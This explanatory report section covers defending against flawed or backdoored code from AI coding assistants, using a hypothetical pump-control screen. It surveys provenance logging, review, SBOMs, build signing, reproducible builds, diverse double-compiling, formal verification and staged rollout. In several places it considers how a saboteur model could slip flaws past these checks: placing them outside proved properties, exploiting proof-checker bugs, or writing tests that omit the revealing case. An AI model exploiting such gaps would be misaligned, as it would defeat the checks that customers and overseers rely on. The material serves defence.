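Customers who can't be sure of a model can still check the code it writes. These checks examine the program itself, so they can work whether a flaw came from a backdoor or an accident. In the earlier example, a program should let only supervisors change a pump's maximum pressure but lets any logged-in user do it. If an assistant wrote that program as one screen in a supplier's pump-control software, the supplier, and later the water company that buys the software, would have several chances to find the flaw before the code reaches a pump.

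### Recording, reviewing and testing the change

Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, recommend running an assistant in an isolated environment with few privileges, and logging the files it changes and the outside tools it calls. They support this with argument rather than measurements. These precautions limit what a compromised assistant can do to the supplier's other systems. They don't protect the pressure screen, because the assistant had permission to write the file that contains the flaw.

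The log should also record which model wrote each change. *Full provenance tracking per change*, a guide from the software consultancy VirtusLab, lists the model's version, the context it received, the session and the number of attempts. The log should name the underlying model as well as the product. A supplier that had recorded only "Composer 2" might not realise that a warning about Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2 is built on, applied to its own code. Such a record doesn't show whether the code is good, and it will have gaps if programmers paste in code from a chat window.

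Someone else should then read the change. Version 1.2 of SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, added levels for source code control. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, the copy of the code from which releases are made. This makes it harder for one person to slip something in, as Jia Tan did with XZ, but the framework gives no figure for how many bad changes it stops. The experiments on reviewers are not encouraging, since most developers with a poisoned code generator accepted its suggestions. The pressure screen would be easy to approve because its flaw is a missing line.

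A simple test, logging in as an ordinary operator and trying to change the limit, would expose the flaw. But someone has to think of that test, and an assistant that writes both the code and the tests may leave it out. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, would probably miss the flaw because it relies on visible failures such as crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the general problem. Logic bugs break the unwritten rules for how a program should behave, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A supplier that used a language model to look for these bugs would be wise to choose one from a different developer than the model that wrote the code.

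### Listing the components

Most software products contain many components that the supplier did not write. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components and their versions. The need for such lists became obvious in December 2021, when a serious vulnerability was found in Log4j, a free library that a huge number of Java programs use for logging. Many organisations didn't know where they had it and had to search for it. Accurate lists would have let them look up much of this information. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

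A software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of components in a product, helps only once somebody knows that a component is bad. In February 2024, an SBOM showing the latest version of XZ Utils would have alarmed nobody, because the backdoor in it had not yet been discovered. The pressure screen would not be listed, because the assistant wrote it as part of the product. An assistant can also reproduce part of a library in new code instead of importing it, and the SBOM would not list that code either.

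### Signing the build

The supplier's build system next compiles the source code into the binary that customers install. A build record shows which source, tools and machine produced that binary. SLSA grades these records too. At Build Level 1 a record exists, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious step can't forge a record.

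SLSA compares this protection to a tamper-evident seal and a factory stamp. The stamp shows which factory filled a tin, but not whether the recipe was safe. The pressure screen would get a valid signature and an accurate record, because its flaw was in the source code before the build began. SLSA does not claim to catch this flaw, and it does not cover code quality or producers who create malicious software on purpose. An early draft of SLSA also explains that each link in the supply chain has its own level, so a product with an excellent build record can contain components with no record at all.

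Attackers can also obtain genuine credentials. Coker reports that criminals extracted access tokens from the memory of machines that build projects on GitHub, and that their altered open-source packages passed automated trust checks.

### Rebuilding from the source

A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the same source with the same tools and get a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds are not reproducible for mundane reasons, such as a timestamp in the file, and developers have to remove these differences first. The Debian project has done so for the large majority of its packages, so the method is practical at scale.

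An independent rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which was missing from the company's stored source code. It would not expose the flaw in the pressure screen, because both builds would include it. It could also fail if both builders used the same corrupted compiler, as in the attack Thompson described in 1984.

David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered Thompson with a method that uses a second compiler to check the first. Let $C(s,B)$ be the binary that results when compiler $B$ compiles source code $s$. The suspect compiler is the binary $A$, and its published source is $s_A$. An earlier compiler, the parent, supposedly produced $A$ from that source, and the parent's own source is $s_P$. The tester takes an unrelated compiler $T$ and computes

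$$
B_1=C(s_P,\,T),\qquad B_2=C(s_A,\,B_1)
$$

and then compares $B_2$ with $A$.

The first result, $B_1$, will usually look very different from the parent's binary, because different compilers translate the same source differently, and it may even be for another type of processor. But $B_1$ and an untampered parent come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same file when they compile $s_A$. If $A$ is untampered, $B_2$ therefore matches it exactly. If $A$ contains Thompson's alteration and the published source does not, $B_2$ lacks the alteration and the two files differ. In Thompson's case the compiler was its own parent, so $s_P$ and $s_A$ are the same.

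The parent compiler has to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler could contain a backdoor of its own, as long as that backdoor does not affect this job. The defender can choose the second compiler after the attacker has acted. Wheeler proved in 2009 that the method works if its assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

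Passing the test shows only that the source code accurately represents the binary, so a compiler with harmful code in its source would pass. Wheeler still considers the test a large gain, because reviewers can read source code far more easily than binaries.

### Why comparing two assistants is weaker

Wheeler's check relies on an exact match, so it would not work for comparing code from two AI models, even if they came from different companies and were given the same request. Source code fixes what a compiled program must do, but a request in plain language leaves many choices open, and two correct programs can differ in almost every line. Their output can differ too. For example, two sound encryption programs will each pick a fresh random key, so the same record comes out scrambled differently every time.

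Testers can compare behaviour instead, at least where the correct output is clear. Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of checking, rewrote some operating system code from the language C in the language Rust and fed identical inputs to both versions. After the engineers fixed one difference, 54,019 runs showed no others. A mismatch also led them to a real defect in the calculation of a memory size, which multiplies an image's width, height and bits per pixel. For a large enough image, the result does not fit into 32 bits. With 32 bits per pixel and 16,384 pixels each way, for example, the product is

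$$
32\times16{,}384\times16{,}384=2^{33}
$$

and a 32-bit calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by $2^{32}$, which is zero.

Agreement between two programs in testing proves much less than a difference does. If they differ on one input in a million, 54,019 random inputs have only about a 5% chance of revealing the difference. Good fuzzers do better than random testing because they steer towards parts of the program they haven't yet reached, but they could still miss a planted secret password.

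Two programs can also share a mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and ran the results on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. AI models probably have more in common than those programmers did, since they learn from much of the same public code. The assistants that Kahn and Hastings tested shared many of their flaws. Comparison would catch the flaw in the pressure screen if one assistant included the supervisor check, the other left it out, and the tests included an ordinary operator. If both left it out, the comparison would miss the flaw because their programs would agree.

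### Proving that code has a property

A test tries some inputs. Formal verification can cover all of them, with a mathematical proof of a statement such as

$$
\text{for every } x\in X,\quad \varphi(x,P(x))
$$

where $P(x)$ is what the program does with the input $x$, $X$ is the set of inputs under consideration, and $\varphi$ is the property somebody wants to guarantee. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step.

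The method suits code from an untrusted model because nobody has to trust the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A saboteur's model could get a false proof accepted only by exploiting a mistake in the checker, which is why developers keep checkers small.

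Proving code correct used to take too much work for nearly all software. The best-known example is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of code and took about 20 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 375 lines, although nearly half of that time went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. In one stage of the work, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and static analysis.

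Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing free software, and already had small test programs that fuzzers use to feed them inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases it had to repair bugs first. Rocq, a long-established proof checker, confirmed the results.

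Going from 20 person-years to a few weeks is a big change, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification describes and nothing that contradicts it. The proofs for the 123 libraries show that certain test programs don't fail in certain ways. This is still valuable, because many of the vulnerabilities attackers use are memory errors and no amount of fuzzing could give the same guarantee.

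Claude's proofs are about compiled programs, and the seL4 team has also checked the compiler's output on some types of processor. A proof about a binary holds even if the compiler has been tampered with, so it is another defence against the compiler backdoor Thompson described, provided the proved property rules that backdoor out. However, the proof covers only that binary. Claude's proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design used in most servers and office computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is probably the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. The x86 design is harder to model than RISC-V, and the project aims for a reusable method that works at a large scale.

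### What a proof leaves out

The pressure screen would pass a proof like those for the 123 libraries, because it never crashes. To catch the flaw, the supplier would have to state the rule that the code breaks:

$$
\text{for every user } u,\quad \text{changes\_limit}(u)\Rightarrow\text{supervisor}(u)
$$

With this property, no proof would succeed until somebody fixed the screen. But the formula refers only to people the system lists as supervisors. If a different function wrongly added every new user to that list, the screen would satisfy the formula and anyone could still change the limit. A saboteur's model could put its flaw anywhere the stated properties don't cover.

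People can also mistake a weak property for a strong one. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Following another team's method, Vempaty and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions to one set of tasks, but 94.7% of those accepted did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9% were tied to a separate specification.

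Those figures show that "verified" can describe very little, but they do not mean that 98% of the proofs were worthless. The verifier had still established more basic facts, such as that the program finishes, and Vempaty and colleagues note that a property written directly into the code can be meaningful. In the team's own system, which requires a link to a specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

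Every proof also depends on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for that kernel: the hardware works as described, and some hand-written low-level code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

A test of one verified program found faults in code that its proofs did not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent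 found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Readers used to assume that a verified system had worthwhile properties because experts had spent years on it and others had examined the result. Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the volume of such software a thousandfold, far beyond what those experts can examine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification rather than writing proofs. A supplier that distrusts its assistant should have people who understand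 the pumps the code controls write or at least approve the specification, because leaving that to the assistant too would mean trusting the model again.

### Installing the update

When the water company receives a signed update, it can install it on a test bench or at one pumping station, wait, and then extend it to the rest. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software went out to customers everywhere at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped it. The company has since introduced staged releases for updates of that kind.

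A waiting period reveals only the faults that appear during it. The malicious code in the SolarWinds update stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and another backdoor could stay inactive much longer. The pressure screen would work perfectly at the first station until an ordinary operator happened to trigger the backdoor.

Separating the control network from the office network keeps most outsiders away from the screen, but it does not keep out the flawed code, which an engineer brings across as an approved update. An intruder already on the control network could then change the limit with only an operator's password, whereas a correct screen would require a supervisor's. Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks new programs unless someone turns it, but this works only if staff use it. At the Saudi plant that the Triton malware hit in 2017, the switch had been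 left in the position that allows reprogramming. In the example of the pump, a mechanical relief valve would still limit the pressure.

### Official rules and guidance

Version 1.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, published in February 2022, recommends that software makers protect their code from tampering, review and test it, and keep provenance data for the components of each release. A companion profile for AI, published in July 2024, adds practices for model developers, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning. The profile does not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code because it assumes that developers will check all source code before they use it. The studies of how rarely people review AI-written changes give reason to doubt that assumption. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of the framework in December 2025.

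The framework is voluntary, but from 2022 US policy required federal agencies' software suppliers to attest that they followed practices drawn from it. The White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and applies to most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Manufacturers must assess security risks, take care when using components from other companies, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. This reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from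 11 December 2027.

The Act also requires an SBOM, but the list only has to include top-level components, the ones the product uses directly. The Treck networking library was often several steps further down, so a list that met the minimum could have left it out. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list either, so a water company that wants it may have to negotiate for it in the contract.

CISA, the US agency that protects infrastructure from cyberattacks, issued principles for AI in operational technology in December 2025, together with agencies from Australia, Britain and other countries. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers about any AI inside their products, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to make sure a plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They strongly discourage letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is mainly about AI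 that runs in a plant, and offers less help with conventional control software that a supplier wrote using an AI assistant. Neither NIST's framework nor the European law specifically requires a supplier to record which model wrote which code.

### Finding and replacing the code later

A record of which model wrote which code becomes essential if investigators announce that a particular model had a backdoor. A water company, for example, would then have to find which of its machines run code that the model wrote. The supplier's change records show what the model wrote, the build records show which releases contain those changes, and the water company's own inventory shows where it installed each release. In August 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on building such inventories.

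The search fails wherever one of these records has a gap. If each of the three covered 90% of cases, and the gaps were unrelated, the water company would find only

$$
0.9^3\approx73\%
$$

of the affected code.

Records also determine how much code the supplier has to check. The hypothetical team that merges 52,000 changes a year would merge 26,000 in six months. If the suspect model wrote 10% of those, the team would have 2,600 changes to check, which would take 1,300 hours at half an hour each. If the team didn't know which changes were the model's, it would have to check all 26,000, which would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's working time.

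VirtusLab's guide recommends making the records searchable, so that a supplier could list every change by a given model in the past 30 days. For industrial equipment, the records would have to go back 15 years or more. They would also need to include the exact version of the model, because a company that offers a model online can replace it without changing its name. Version-control tools usually credit a line to whoever last changed it, so an engineer who tidied up a file can appear to have written it. The supplier therefore has to trace each suspect change forward through later edits and copies.

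Finding the code doesn't show which parts of it are harmful, and reviewers miss too many flaws for a second reading to identify those parts reliably. For functions that could endanger people, it is safer to have a person or an unrelated model rewrite the code from the requirements, and to test the new version against written properties. Meanwhile, the operator can go back to an older release if it has kept an offline copy along with the controllers' programs and settings. It will then have to protect that release against any vulnerabilities the newer one had fixed.

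When the SolarWinds attack became public in December 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected products by noon the next day. An office can manage for a while without a network management program, but a water company can't switch off its pump controllers unless its staff know how to run the pumps by hand.
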